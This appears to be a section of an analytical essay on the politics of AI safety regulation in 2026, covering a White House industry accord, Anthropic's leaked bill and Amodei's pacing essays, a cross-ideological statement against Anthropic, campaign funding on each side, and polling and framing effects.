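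On September 29 Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign what he called a "morally binding" accord. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start," while Sacks treated the job as done. Both could praise the accord because it mentions future laws only vaguely. That month the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

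In November Trump told the CBS program *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not put the United States far behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Eleven days later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone had changed a good deal, but he had not yet supported a binding limit on any AI company.

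### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's second essay

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

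The rule for blocking a model puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to block it, as Thierer's permissionless innovation would. This fits badly with Amodei's own view that government is slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A court that moved nearly that slowly would probably be too late to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

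On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed more demanding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. This is much like Danaher's modest optimism, in which a good outcome depends on what people do together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

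Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a sacrifice for Anthropic, and good evidence that Amodei means what he says. But six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he hopes for, and Anthropic's rivals did not stop. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days.

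Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) he calls for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Lifland and Amodei both worry about China and AI. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, which nobody has measured.

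On the same day as Amodei's second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, he warned that AI may be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. This is Collingridge's worry about acting too late, applied to a change that might be irreversible. Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, incident reporting and independent checks when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This order protects British companies from stricter rules than their competitors face, but it could leave Britain without a law if the talks fail.

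### An alliance against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation." The signers include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. Steven Pinker and the environmentalist Bill McKibben also signed.

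The statement works as a compromise because each group can find its own complaint in it. Soares can object to the race, Verdon to the regulation, and both to a company gathering so much power. The statement proposes no policy. If it had called for a ban on self-improving AI, Soares would probably have signed gladly, but Verdon could hardly have done so. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a "rare coalition," but they would find it hard to agree on a law.

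The opposing camp is mixed as well. Amodei and Sacks both praised the White House accord, and Sanders and Greene have both argued against leaving AI companies alone. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the debate, describes a range of competing ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Many of these alliances make more sense as agreements about who should hold power than about how dangerous AI is.

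### Who pays for each side

The best-funded political group on the optimists' side is Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. On the other side, Anthropic funded Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

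| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $125 million in 2025 | The group's announcement |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump | $25 million in 2025 | Federal election filings |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | The company's announcement |
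| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021 | The institute's tax filing |

Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects in 2024, according to disclosure filings. OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million.

The largest regular funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization had spent about $336 million on AI safety by mid-2023, according to a tally by Stephen McAleese on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can fairly ask whether his philanthropy aligns with his financial interests.

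These totals don't measure each side's political power. Much of the safety money pays for technical research, and a gift to an institute can last for decades, while a super PAC may spend its money in a single election. Donors also don't always fund the side that matches their stance. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist but made the largest gift on the precautionary side. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, but in November 2026 he and Altman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

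Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group critical of AI companies, looked for industry influence in the online reaction to Coxon. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult." All nine surged right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or similar groups.

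Criticism can surge after big news without coordination, since people who dislike an idea tend to attack it whenever it is in the headlines. Johnston also chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show how much of the public's skepticism came from industry. He found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. He admits that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI.

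### How much the stances caused

Amodei had expected both great benefits and serious dangers from AI for a decade, so his general outlook can't explain why he called for a slowdown in September 2026. Both reasons he gives are recent events. Trump and Sanders also knew about the attack on Hugging Face, but Trump called the danger a hoax and Sanders demanded a ban. The incidents help explain why so many people spoke up that autumn, while the different stances they held help explain why their demands varied so much.

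Rivalry with China influenced nearly every American proposal. Trump's main condition for accepting guardrails concerned China, and the rivalry was one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt. But it did not persuade the Senate to block state laws, and the United States and China still started work on a hotline. Fear of China seems to limit how far American politicians will act alone more than what they will discuss.

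The effect of money is harder to judge. Large technology companies supported overriding state laws and lost 99 to 1. SB 53 became law despite opposition from parts of the industry, but it was much weaker than SB 1047, and lobbying may well be part of the reason. Commercial interest can't explain everything, because Brockman and Anthropic both profit from selling advanced AI but have funded opposing political groups. Still, Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so strict rules might hurt its business less than its rivals'.

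Politicians also had elections to think about. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed AI development. After Coxon resigned, AI's importance to voters rose more in a week than it had in the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research polling that Johnston cites. CBS broadcast Trump's remark about guardrails within a week of the midterm elections. That timing fits an electoral motive, though he may also have responded to advice from the technology executives he had met.

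Support for a particular law depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. In a 2024 poll, the California Chamber of Commerce described SB 1047 to voters as a law that would create a new agency, threaten small startups with huge fines and perhaps drive jobs out of the state. 28 percent supported it and 46 percent opposed it. When the AI Policy Institute, which favors safety rules, described a law requiring safety tests for powerful models, clear majorities supported it. The two organizations surveyed different people at different times, but the wording surely accounts for much of the gap.

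In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others only described the think tank. Legislators were more likely to click on the links in the first two kinds of email, and stories worked about as well as expertise. A story like Coxon's could therefore get a legislator's attention as effectively as a technical report. But the experiment measured clicks, and a legislator who reads about AI may still vote for either side.
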